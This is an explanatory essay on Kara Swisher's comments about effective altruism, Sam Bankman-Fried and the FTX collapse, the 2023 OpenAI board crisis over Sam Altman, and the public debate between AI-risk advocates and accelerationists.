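# Kara Swisher on effective altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried and AI safety factions

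## Background: Swisher, effective altruism, FTX and the OpenAI board

Kara Swisher (born 1962) is an American journalist and podcast host who has covered the internet business since 1994. She reported on AOL and the first dot-com companies for *The Washington Post*, joined *The Wall Street Journal* in 1997, and started the All Things Digital conference with her *Journal* colleague Walt Mossberg in 2003. In 2014 they founded Recode, a technology news site, which Vox Media bought the following year. She wrote opinion pieces for *The New York Times* from 2018 to 2022. She has hosted *Pivot*, a news commentary podcast, with the New York University professor Scott Galloway since 2018, and the interview podcast *On with Kara Swisher* since September 2022. Her memoir, *Burn Book*, came out in February 2024. Much of her work depends on access to the people she covers. Sloan (2026), in *Kara Swisher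 took Silicon Valley by force*, a profile for the Associated Press, noted that she often texts technology and business leaders and puts out four podcasts most weeks. In October, Fischer (2026), in *Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway to launch Pivot Post newsletter*, reported that she and Galloway plan to start a newsletter.

Swisher's remarks about people who fear advanced AI come largely from her coverage of Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. Swisher had known Altman since his first start-up, and she broke several of the stories about the affair. Soon afterwards she discussed it with Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor who hosts a podcast for CAFE. She spoke of "P(doom) people" (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe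 for humanity) and did not mention effective altruism by name. But two of the directors had worked in that movement, and its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had damaged its reputation a year earlier.

### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. They compare causes by asking where an extra dollar or an extra year of work would achieve the most. This leads them to favour large problems that other donors neglect.

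That preference led part of the movement to AI. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a Platformer newsletter column from the middle of the crisis, recounts that EA groups were early funders of research into the possible long-term consequences of AI, well before large language models were widely available. They feared that progress would speed up and compound, and that a superintelligence would arrive before anyone had prepared for it. Hardly anyone else was funding such work, so a small grant could make a large difference. Longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations, saw even larger stakes, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent the existence of every generation that might have followed. Other effective altruists rejected or never adopted these priorities and kept giving to causes such as global health.

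Earning to give, a career plan that grew out of the same comparisons, means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income, on the theory that the donations will do more good than working for a charity would. Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known example. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and went to the trading firm Jane Street intending to give his earnings away. In 2017 he co-founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies, and in 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where customers could trade them.

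In 2022, months before his fall, Bankman-Fried explained his reasoning to Rob Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Someone who spends money on himself gains less from a second million than from the first, and losing everything would hurt him far more than doubling his fortune would help. Bankman-Fried thought a donor's position was different. He said that fighting a single tropical disease could absorb a billion dollars a year, and he guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. Up to that point, the last dollar does roughly as much good as the first, so the donor can rank his choices by expected value alone, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

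Wiblin gave the example of someone with $10 billion who takes an even bet that will leave him with either $20 billion or nothing. The expected value is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or $10 billion, which is what he had before. Wiblin called such a bet madness for a private person but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried agreed completely.

He had decided to start FTX in the same way. He was as optimistic about the exchange as anyone at Alameda, but he put its chance of any success at 20 percent. He roughly estimated that the leading exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year. A fifth of that was about $400 million a year, which he cut to perhaps $100 million because even a successful FTX might not become the biggest. He expected to fail, but thought the expected return still justified going ahead.

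### The collapse of FTX

In Wiblin's example the gambler stakes his own fortune. An exchange holds its customers' money.

By the time of the interview, Bankman-Fried was worth tens of billions of dollars, and Wiblin introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. He had paid out much less than he had committed. He said he had given away between $50 million and $100 million so far, much of it to lobby for spending on pandemic preparedness. His new FTX Foundation, under Nick Beckstead, aimed to give more than $100 million that year, and he hoped to reach billions a year within five to ten years. Asked how likely he was to give less than $1 billion in total, he put the odds below 10 percent.

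FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after a rush of withdrawals that it could not meet. Three weeks later, Roberts (2022) wrote in a scathing newsletter, *Sam Bankman-Fried's big interview was a train wreck*, that Bankman-Fried had raided customer accounts to plug holes in his trading firm. On 17 November 2022, exactly a year before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 80,000 Hours attached a note to its interview with Bankman-Fried. The episode had presented him as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career, and the note reads: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

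On 2 November 2023, a federal jury in New York found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and each juror confirmed the verdict when polled by the court, according to the transcript in the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Verdict Proceedings*. This was fifteen days before the events at OpenAI, so the verdict was still recent when reporters began looking into the directors' backgrounds. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

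On 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in New York upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and the forfeiture. He had argued that he could have repaid FTX's customers in full. The judges held that this did not matter, given what they called "robust" evidence of his part in the fraud, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reported. He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

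In September he asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial for this type of fraud, and whether the Constitution permits such a large forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. YesPress' online profile *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026) reported that the petition was still pending on 23 October 2026, with the government's response due on 16 November.

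### How OpenAI's board controlled the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, did not want a single profit-seeking company to control the superintelligence they hoped to build. They set out to raise $1 billion in donations, but computing power cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could sell investors shares in its future profits, up to a cap.

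The nonprofit still owned and controlled the company that controlled the capped-profit business. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held only a minority stake in that business. Swisher and Bharara put Microsoft's commitment at $12 billion or $13 billion, part of it in computing time and not all of it delivered. Despite this investment, Microsoft had no seat on the board. Swisher explained that the for-profit arm had no board of its own, only a chief executive who answered to the nonprofit's directors.

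Those directors had an unusual duty. OpenAI (2023), in the announcement of Altman's dismissal, said the board governed all of the company's activities and had a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The independent directors held no equity. They could dismiss the chief executive or halt the work on AGI altogether, even if that hurt a business that investors valued at up to $90 billion. The bylaws also let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

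OpenAI's board shrank from nine members to six during 2023, so four votes became enough for a majority. Three directors left that year: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. According to Swisher, the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

| Director | Position on 17 November 2023 | On the board after 29 November 2023 |
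|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No (returned in March 2024) |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | No |

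The first three worked for OpenAI and the last three did not. OpenAI's announcement described the majority of the board as independent. This was true after Altman and Brockman left, when three of the four remaining directors were independent, but that morning the board had been evenly split.

Toner and McCauley are the two board members with a documented connection to effective altruism. Platformer reported that both "have worked in the effective altruism movement" but did not list the posts they had held. Platformer did not connect D'Angelo to the movement, and OpenAI identified him only as the head of Quora, though some accounts of the crisis have placed him in the movement as well. The label is best left off him without evidence such as a post he held or a statement he made. On that count, people from the movement held two of the six board seats before the dismissal and two of the remaining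 four after it.

### From the dismissal to the new board

The crisis ran from a Friday to the following Tuesday night, although the formal change of board took another week.

- **17 November.** At about noon in San Francisco the board told Altman on a video call that he was out, and it made the news public within the hour. It gave as its reason that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, a phrase whose meaning people have argued over ever since. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board took the chair away from Brockman but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned a few hours later, and three senior researchers followed.
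- **18 November.** Talks about Altman's return began. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle to resign and then let the deadline pass.
- **19 November.** Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.
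- **20 November.** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter in which they threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and 745 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Sutskever was one of them, and he apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.
- **21 November.** Shear had himself threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the affair. Late that evening the two sides reached a deal for Altman's return. It was already 22 November on the East Coast, which is why accounts differ on the date.
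- **29 November.** Altman formally became chief executive again, as Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported. Murati went back to her old post.

The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In messages to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. On 8 December, Taylor announced that he and Summers had chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale to carry it out. The lawyers finished in March 2024. Altman then rejoined the board with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general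 counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

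## How Swisher describes effective altruists, AI safety advocates and their opponents

### Bankman-Fried by name, effective altruism not

Swisher discussed Bankman-Fried on the CBS programme *Face the Nation*, where she and Galloway were guests, nine days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Her remarks, in CBS News' *Transcript* (2022), were more about regulators than about him. She said the agencies were only starting to work out how to regulate crypto and that Washington "moves at a glacial pace". They had consulted Bankman-Fried "quite a bit", and he had called for regulation himself, which she found "somewhat ironic". She expected "some sort of fraud case" and agreed with Galloway that "someone's going to jail". She was right, as a jury convicted Bankman-Fried within a year, but the Justice Department was already investigating when she spoke.

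Swisher did not mention Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Galloway came a little closer to the subject when he said that Americans worship tech billionaires and had hoped Bankman-Fried was "kind of the next Jesus". Swisher endorsed Galloway's prediction that Bankman-Fried would go to jail, but not that remark.

No statement in which Swisher judges effective altruism by name has come to light, from that week or since, though she may well have made one, since she puts out four podcasts most weeks. The closest is a general complaint from March 2024, when Altman interviewed her on stage in San Francisco about her memoir. In City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024), she told him that too many people in tech "get a savior complex", which then turns into an "autocrat complex". She was talking about founders who say they are changing the world when they are making money, though the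 remark could easily be taken to describe Bankman-Fried. She contrasted these founders with people like Reed Hastings of Netflix, who knew he was running a movie service.

### Decelerationists and *The Terminator*

Swisher has other names for people who fear advanced AI. Speaking to Bharara in November 2023, she called them "P(doom) people", "decels" (decelerationists, who want AI development slowed) and "doom scrollers", a term that usually means people who cannot stop reading bad news. In front of Altman, she called them "a whole gang of people who are tech decelerationists". She contrasted them with accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible with few restrictions. Few people call themselves "decels", a word used mostly by their opponents.

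Swisher's main example against the decelerationists is a plea she received during the weekend of the OpenAI crisis. An opponent of Altman reminded her that she had been a critic of tech and said, "if you don't help stop Sam Altman, humanity is doomed." Swisher thought that was "a little much." She replied that this was the plot of *The Terminator*, the film series in which a defence computer turns on the human race, with Altman as the scientist the heroes have to kill.

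Altman assumed the speaker was a director and asked which one. Swisher, who had just explained that she heard such talk from well beyond the people close to the board, would not say. "You won," she told him. "Be generous with your win." The story has no named speaker, we have only Swisher's word for it, and she told it to Altman, whom it flatters. It may still be true, since sources do say overheated things to reporters in the middle of a fight, but one sentence from one person doesn't show what the whole "gang" believed.

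Swisher told Bharara in CAFE's interview that about ten years before the crisis, she was at a dinner party where the guests discussed their P(doom), and many of them thought doom was coming. She thought they went straight to catastrophe, rather than to cancer research or education, because they had "been steeped in sci-fi and Terminator and gaming".

That may explain where a belief came from, but it leaves open whether the belief is true. The comparison with the film also misses the usual form of the worry. Swisher had heard a better version from Elon Musk, who she says was the first person to discuss artificial general intelligence with her at length. He first said AI would kill us, then that it would treat us like house cats, and then that we were an anthill and it was building a highway. "Okay, but those are not gonna kill us," she recalled thinking. But the highway would kill the ants,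 even though its builders have nothing against them. Many safety researchers similarly argue that a very capable system with a badly specified goal could do enormous harm without malice, an argument Swisher doesn't address.

By Swisher's own standards, a taste for science fiction cannot disqualify anyone either. That evening with Altman, she explained her hopes for technology through *Star Trek* and her fears through *Star Wars*, and said that science fiction "really does inform a lot of how we feel".

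The fear also extends well beyond dinner parties. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research more priority. The survey measures opinion rather than risk, and the researchers could all be wrong. But too many people share the worry for *The Terminator* to explain much of it.

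### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Swisher is, if anything, harsher about the other camp, and she singles out Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape. He published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, a month before the crisis. Swisher told Altman it was terrible. When he asked why, she said it came down to "either with us or against us". Its side was against "the elites", which she thought absurd from one of the richest people in the world. "Did something happen to your jet this morning?" she asked Andreessen, who wasn't there. In her paraphrase, anyone who doesn't call the technology the best thing since sliced bread becomes a "media elite/academic/negative person".

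Swisher said the industry has "a record of some damage" and that many of the people in a hurry are "adult toddlers" who do not remember what they have done. She recalled telling people at Facebook, when they were discussing live video, that somebody would obviously put a camera on his head and murder people. They told her she was terrible. She blames social media, gerrymandering and Fox News for American polarisation.

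Swisher faults the decelerationists for a prediction that nobody can yet check, and the accelerationists for conduct that she watched for thirty years. That probably explains much of the difference in her tone towards them. She put Altman in a sensible centre between the two groups, telling him that he did "a pretty good job" of keeping both the dangers and the benefits in view, though she may have been more generous because he was sitting opposite her.

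### Her own view of the risks

"I'm not a techno optimist and I'm not a doom scroller," Swisher told Bharara, who asked whether that put her in the middle. With Altman, she began to call her position a happy medium, then corrected herself: "it's not a medium, it's that there are massive dangers". She fears people using AI, which is a separate concern rather than a mix of the two camps' views.

Swisher sorts the risks of AI roughly by how soon they could arrive. Lost jobs and discrimination come first, because regulation could reduce them now. She experienced a minor near-term harm herself when *Burn Book* came out and many badly written imitations appeared on Amazon, some credited to invented Kara Swishers. She wrote to Amazon's chief executive to ask what he was doing with her intellectual property. She places killer robots and pandemics developed with AI further off. She said those need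 a worldwide "no", and that most countries have to support some common rules, even though not all will agree.

Swisher was relaying the views of people she relied on, who seemed to think the idea of self-aware AI was "overblown at this point, at this moment". Bharara asked whether they meant the danger or the chance of getting there at all. "Oh, that's the hope, right?" she said, and reminded him that nobody had thought we could get to the moon. So she was not denying that artificial general intelligence would come, but she conflated it with self-awareness. A machine could match people at most intellectual work without being aware of anything.

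Swisher singled out Geoffrey Hinton as an expert she respected. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google that year and warned about the dangers of AI. She described him as wanting "some level of accountability and regulation". He does, but his concerns go further. In May 2023, he and Altman both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If taking extinction seriously makes someone a P(doom) person, the label fits both Hinton and Altman, the executive her anonymous source wanted her to stop.

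Swisher returns most often to the danger of concentrated power. She told Bharara that consolidation in the industry was "probably my biggest worry, one of them", and she credited Musk with having seen it early. She had this worry long before ChatGPT. When Google tried to buy or control Yahoo, a deal that she thought would give it 97 percent of the search market, she quoted Yeats's poem about the beast slouching towards Bethlehem to Google's founders. When they protested that they were nice people, she answered that a bad person would run Google someday, because bad people "always come for powerful technology". Her criticism extended to Altman. Months before the crisis, On with Kara Swisher opened their interview about GPT-4 by introducing OpenAI as a nonprofit that was "now very much for profit and a hundred percent scarier", though she said she was kidding and then said she wasn't.

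Swisher does not want AI slowed, chiefly because she thinks nobody can slow it. "AI is not stopping," she told Bharara. "There's too much money, too much power." She agreed with his point that a company that slows its own work does not slow anyone else's. She also worried that China would dominate if the United States did not take part, and that Chinese AI would be built for surveillance. She instead wants regulation, transparency, less consolidation, and a government that listens to academics and researchers as well as company heads. She called President Biden's executive order on AI, then a month old, "directionally correct" but not enough.

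Swisher argues largely by analogy. She likes the French theorist Paul Virilio's line that whoever invents the ship invents the shipwreck, and she adds that the industry has given us too many shipwrecks and no lighthouse. She also points out that trolleys in New York ran people over until the city put the tracks overhead, and that people keep using electricity even though it electrocutes some of them. She told Altman, "Every technology does sort itself out eventually."

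In fairness to the safety advocates, I think their real disagreement with Swisher is about whether people could learn from a major AI accident, and has little to do with temperament. New York could learn from its trolley accidents because most New Yorkers survived them. People who take the risk of extinction seriously believe that the first big AI accident might be one that nobody gets to learn from. If they are right, safeguards have to come before the technology, and delay may be worth a great deal. If Swisher is right that AI resembles trolleys and electricity, delay mostly postpones the cancer drugs. Her examples depend on that resemblance. And when she says that we should "try to imagine every possible thing an autocrat could do with this", she recommends the same habit of mind that she teases in the dinner guests, but with a human villain instead of a machine.

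### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Kara Swisher*, an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, Swisher called President Trump's ties to the tech elite "an existential threat to humanity". She described the members of that elite as rich, similar people whose money and political contacts let them run everything. She was applying the safety advocates' phrase "existential threat" to a political alliance, while they generally use it to mean extinction or something close to it.

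In April 2026 Swisher said she would rather have Ted Cruz, the conservative Republican senator from Texas, make decisions about AI than the tech industry, according to the title and summary of Newcomer's *Kara Swisher — "I'd rather have Ted Cruz make decisions about AI"* (2026). The conversation also covered Andreessen, the industry's discovery that it could buy Washington, and the harm that chatbots do to children. Her preference for an elected official, who is accountable to others even if she might not vote for him, fits her earlier complaint to Altman that Mark Zuckerberg controls his company's stock and cannot be fired.

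Her emphasis has shifted from the size of the companies to their power over government. There is no sign that she now supports slowing AI down. She was careful to limit her remark about self-aware machines to "this moment", and no later statement has surfaced in which she revises or repeats it, so it is best quoted with its year.

### Who belongs to which camp

Even in 2023, dividing the AI debate into two camps was too simple. People's P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, doesn't determine whether they want to slow its development. Musk, for example, warned Swisher about AI before almost anyone else did, but he also helped fund OpenAI and later started a rival AI company. Someone with a low P(doom) may still want slower development to protect jobs. Effective altruism is separate from both questions, and many of its followers never took up AI as a cause.

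Other writers of the time did name the movement. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a hostile newsletter essay written during the crisis, lumps together "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and "effective altruists" as a "bizarre class of people" prone to panic and fantasy. It concedes that the groups "do not overlap 100%" and that the labels do not fit every director, but maintains that the groups share relationships and philosophical foundations. That is partly right, since effective altruists paid for much of the early research on AI risk, but those ties do not make Hinton, or half the researchers in the survey, members of the movement.

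By 2026 "effective altruist" was being used as a political attack. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, that on 16 September an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with his fist raised. The account wrote in the caption that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The phrase makes sense as an attack only if readers already take "effective altruist" to mean someone who would hold American AI back.

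Some of the people who most want to hold AI back would be insulted to be called effective altruists. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) complains that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to take the lead. Williams therefore thinks effective altruism cannot hold AI back, whereas the Pentagon's caption treats it as doing so. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attack effective altruism by grouping it with transhumanism and five other overlapping Silicon Valley philosophies under the acronym TESCREAL, which they coined in 2023.

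The companies have made the distinction even less clear. A call from inside the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate and slow AI progress, had the people who build the most advanced systems asking for what Swisher had called deceleration. The call set off an argument. Some commentators call the talk of extinction a corporate plot to hype the product, distract from present harms such as plagiarism, or get regulators to shut out smaller rivals. Alexander, who thinks the danger is real, replies that unaffiliated experts are just as worried and that the company leaders said the same things before they had companies. Swisher's dinner party, if she has the date right, is a small piece of evidence on his side.

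Swisher and Galloway discussed White House AI adviser David Sacks's attack on Anthropic in the Pivot episode *Colleges Push Back, Ozempic Price Promise, and White House vs. Anthropic*, and the administration's ban on the company in *Iran War* (2026). No comment by her on the use of "effective altruist" as an insult has been found. Her own terms for the AI factions would not describe Anthropic well, because it builds some of the most powerful models in the world and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the call to pace the frontier.

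## Ideology or a power struggle: Swisher's explanation of Altman's dismissal

On the day of Altman's dismissal, Swisher attributed it to a clash of beliefs. She posted that, as she understood it, the cause was a "misalignment" between the profit and nonprofit adherents at OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) quoted her the same day. By March 2024 she was telling Altman it had been "just a power struggle". She did not withdraw the first explanation when she gave the second, so judging whether she was right requires working out how the two fit together.

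### Her posts and how they held up

Swisher had given up beat reporting years earlier and no longer had a news site to write for, so she posted what she learned on X and Threads. At the City Arts & Lectures event, she told Altman that she started because of rumours she had checked and found to be untrue, including some about his personal life that she considered anti-gay. After that she posted every "little scooplet" she got, partly for accuracy and partly because she enjoyed finding that she could still do it.

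Swisher would not name her sources, and told Altman only that "everybody" had talked to her. She recalled in her CAFE interview that when she texted Altman, he replied that he didn't know what to say. He called her only once the matter was settled. His friends told her more. Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb who was helping Altman get his job back, stayed in contact with Swisher and passed on criticism of the board. The directors said almost nothing in public to explain themselves. A reporter in her position was likely to hear Altman's side more often, however fair she tried to be.

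On the first evening, Swisher predicted "more major departures", and Brockman and three senior researchers left that night. She also wrote two longer posts, which the technology blogger Gruber (2023) quoted. In the first, her sources described a conflict between Altman's push for profit and speed, which some saw as too risky, and a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. Someone on Altman's side called the dismissal a "coup", while another person thought it was the right move. In the second, she reported that the directors who voted against Altman felt he was "manipulative and headstrong".

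Other journalists picked up the first post. Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit* (2023) credited Swisher and other media reports for the story of a rift over OpenAI's mission of building safe AI. Later reporting fits the second post better. In December, The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) reported that directors had seen "a pattern of manipulative behavior" in some of Altman's conversations with them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Altman remembered those conversations very differently.

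Her best-known scoop came on Monday 20 November, when she posted the letter in which OpenAI's staff told the board to resign. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* credited her with putting it online first, although Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* also credited *Wired*. She reported that "505 of 700 employees" had signed, or 72 percent, but the company had about 770 employees, so the share was roughly 66 percent. The error mattered little by the end of the day, when almost the whole staff had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and by Tuesday she was using the right total.

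The writer Gwern lists Swisher's post about Toner under 21 November in a collection of links on Altman. As worded there, sources told her that "some key tension" was between Altman and Toner, who might have been pressed to leave the board. This is a weaker claim than saying that their quarrel was the main cause of the whole affair. *The New York Times* reported at about the same time that Altman had tried to remove Toner in the weeks before his dismissal, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The *Times* report supports Swisher's claim, though it is hard to tell which of them had the story first.

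Early that afternoon in San Francisco, Swisher (2023) posted a thread reporting "fruitful negotiations". She predicted that Altman would return as chief executive, that one director might stay, and that OpenAI would get a larger board, clearer rules for communication between the board and the chief executive, and stronger safety rules. The two sides agreed on Altman's return that night, and D'Angelo was the one director who stayed. The new board began with three members, fewer than the old one, and didn't grow to seven until March.

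Swisher wrongly expected Microsoft to get board seats, "maybe two". She based this on a 49 percent stake and on an interview the day before with Nadella, who had more or less told her that he would not be surprised again. Microsoft got a non-voting observer instead. A December *Financial Times* headline, which Gwern also lists, however, reported OpenAI's clarification that Microsoft held no equity despite its $13 billion investment but was in line for large profits.

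Swisher's thread mixes reporting with opinion, and she labeled the forecast "my take". She called the board "a cipher and a little too doomsday focused", and wrote that the fight was "about money and power for sure", though also about good innovation. The day after the deal, she posted that Altman was no different from most talented founders, "aggressive, sometimes imperious and yes, self-serving".

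### How the balance tipped

Swisher explained the dismissal at length to Bharara about a week after the deal. She said three directors had left in 2023, including Hoffman, who was starting a competing company, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Someone had compared the board to the Supreme Court, she said: "it was even, and then it wasn't even". In her account, the people worried about AI's dangers gained control, Sutskever joined them, and they used their power against Altman, who outshone them and who, they thought, had let the profit-making side grow too large.

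The early steps have good support. Willison (2023), a programmer, linked to the *Times* investigation of the board on his blog and noted that the directors had been fighting for over a year, in part about who should fill the empty seats. He also highlighted the *Times*'s report that a senior scientist and other researchers had gone to the board to push Altman out, failed, and left in 2021 to form Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. So people at OpenAI had wanted him gone well before the board shrank.

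Her account fits the vote count less well. A majority of the six-member board was four votes. The three outside directors could not reach that alone, so nobody "gained control" until Sutskever changed his mind. Only two of the four votes came from directors with a documented connection to effective altruism, Toner and McCauley. Anyone who attributes the dismissal to one shared ideology also has to explain the other two votes.

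Swisher was "not so sure" that D'Angelo feared AI as Toner and McCauley did. He ran Quora and had an AI business of his own, and she thought there "might've been some self-interested issues there". She offered no evidence beyond the business. The possible conflict of interest is a reason to question his motives, but it doesn't establish how he decided his vote.

Swisher said she suspected Sutskever was "the only one who really had pure motives here", but then partly took this back because OpenAI had demoted him a little and he was probably unhappy about it. In her account, he became worried and "sided with the doom scrollers", then signed the letter against his own board when he saw that he had done more damage and handed power to Microsoft. His later testimony gives more of his reasons. It's odd that Swisher treats sincere worry about AI as a pure motive in Sutskever but not in Toner and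 McCauley. She may have thought Toner's motives were mixed because Altman was trying to get Toner off the board, but that doesn't apply to McCauley.

In March 2024 Swisher told Altman that his dismissal was "a very typical, common power struggle" around a company that was "really hot", and that it irritated her when people portrayed it as a great struggle of civilisation. Almost immediately, she also said that the split between decelerationists and accelerationists was "entirely true in terms of point of view". I think these remarks fit together best if people's beliefs decided which side they took, while the fight over board seats explains why it came to a vote that autumn. Critics have read her account as more ideological. Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* interprets both her commentary and *Burn Book* as presenting a company divided between optimists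 like Altman and "doomers" like Sutskever.

"Typical" is the hardest part to defend. In an ordinary boardroom fight, somebody usually wants the chief executive's job or a larger share of the money. The outside directors held no equity, and none of the four who voted to dismiss Altman took his job. Gruber had never heard of a corporate board firing its chief executive behind the chairman's back. "Power struggle" describes the contest over Toner's seat and the vacancies, but it explains little about why the directors wanted the power.

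### Khosla and the "religion" of effective altruism

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and the first venture investor in OpenAI, gave a simpler explanation in an opinion piece he wrote for The Information just after the weekend of the crisis, headlined "OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". He referred to the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and argued that its misapplication "could have set back" the world's path to the benefits of AI, by which he meant free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. The article carried a note that his firm had money in OpenAI.

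Khosla implied, but did not quite assert, that effective altruism had caused the dismissal. His sentence about religion concerns harm that the directors "could have" done, which is a milder claim than his headline. He also wrote as though all the board members shared that religion. His second complaint was that the wrong boards damage companies and that impressive titles, such as Toner's, can give directors a false sense of understanding entrepreneurs.

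Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications adviser who helped Altman during those days, went further and has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. The *Wall Street Journal* was more neutral, reporting in a headline listed by Gwern that a "fervent belief" had split Silicon Valley and fuelled the blow-up at OpenAI.

Effective altruism certainly mattered inside OpenAI. The *Journal* reported that it had loomed over the company's politics for months, particularly after the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and that executives had talked about shedding the association. This shows that the executives saw the movement as a liability, but not that the directors acted on its ideas.

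Swisher agreed with Khosla about much of the board's performance. She also thought the directors were inexperienced and too focused on doom, and she told Bharara that "they weren't technical". Both looked forward to what AI could do for medicine and education, and thought it dangerous to throw out founders early. Swisher said that Google would not exist if its board had thrown Larry Page and Sergey Brin "out the window".

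Unlike Khosla, Swisher named no movement as the cause, and she allowed for ambition, injured pride and D'Angelo's business interests, none of which his explanation depended on. She also didn't share his faith in founders. Khosla held that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones, but Swisher told Bharara that she didn't think anyone was irreplaceable. In her thread of 21 November, she asked the optimists to "tone down bountiful future nonsense", because only some people had got rich from the last round while everyone else "got the bill".

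### The evidence about motive

The first statement from inside OpenAI came from Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, who wrote to staff the morning after the dismissal. He attributed the board's decision to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board, not to "malfeasance" or the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. Fortune (2023) quoted the memo from an Axios report.

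Lightcap's memo is good evidence that the board had not accused Altman of a financial crime or a specific safety violation. It is weaker evidence of what the directors believed, because Lightcap was not a director and was trying to calm a frightened staff. He also wrote about the company's practices, and the directors could have found nothing wrong with those and still doubted that Altman should lead the work on AGI.

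Shear was closer to the decision. The board had just hired him when he posted that it "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". He added that he would have been crazy to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, as Fortune (2023) reported. Shear's account counts against Khosla's view, because directors who wanted to stop the technology would probably not have hired a chief executive on those terms. It also counts against Swisher's first-night report about risky speed, at least if she meant that a particular dispute over speed led to the vote.

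Caution is warranted because Shear ruled out only a "specific disagreement", which leaves room for a general one. He also can't have known the whole case when he posted, since within two days he was threatening to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Platformer judged that his statement and Lightcap's "all but" exonerated Altman. The statements made misconduct look unlikely, but neither man explained the directors' reasoning.

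After she left the board, Toner also wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023). She knew her own motives better than Lightcap or Shear could, but she also had a reputation to protect.

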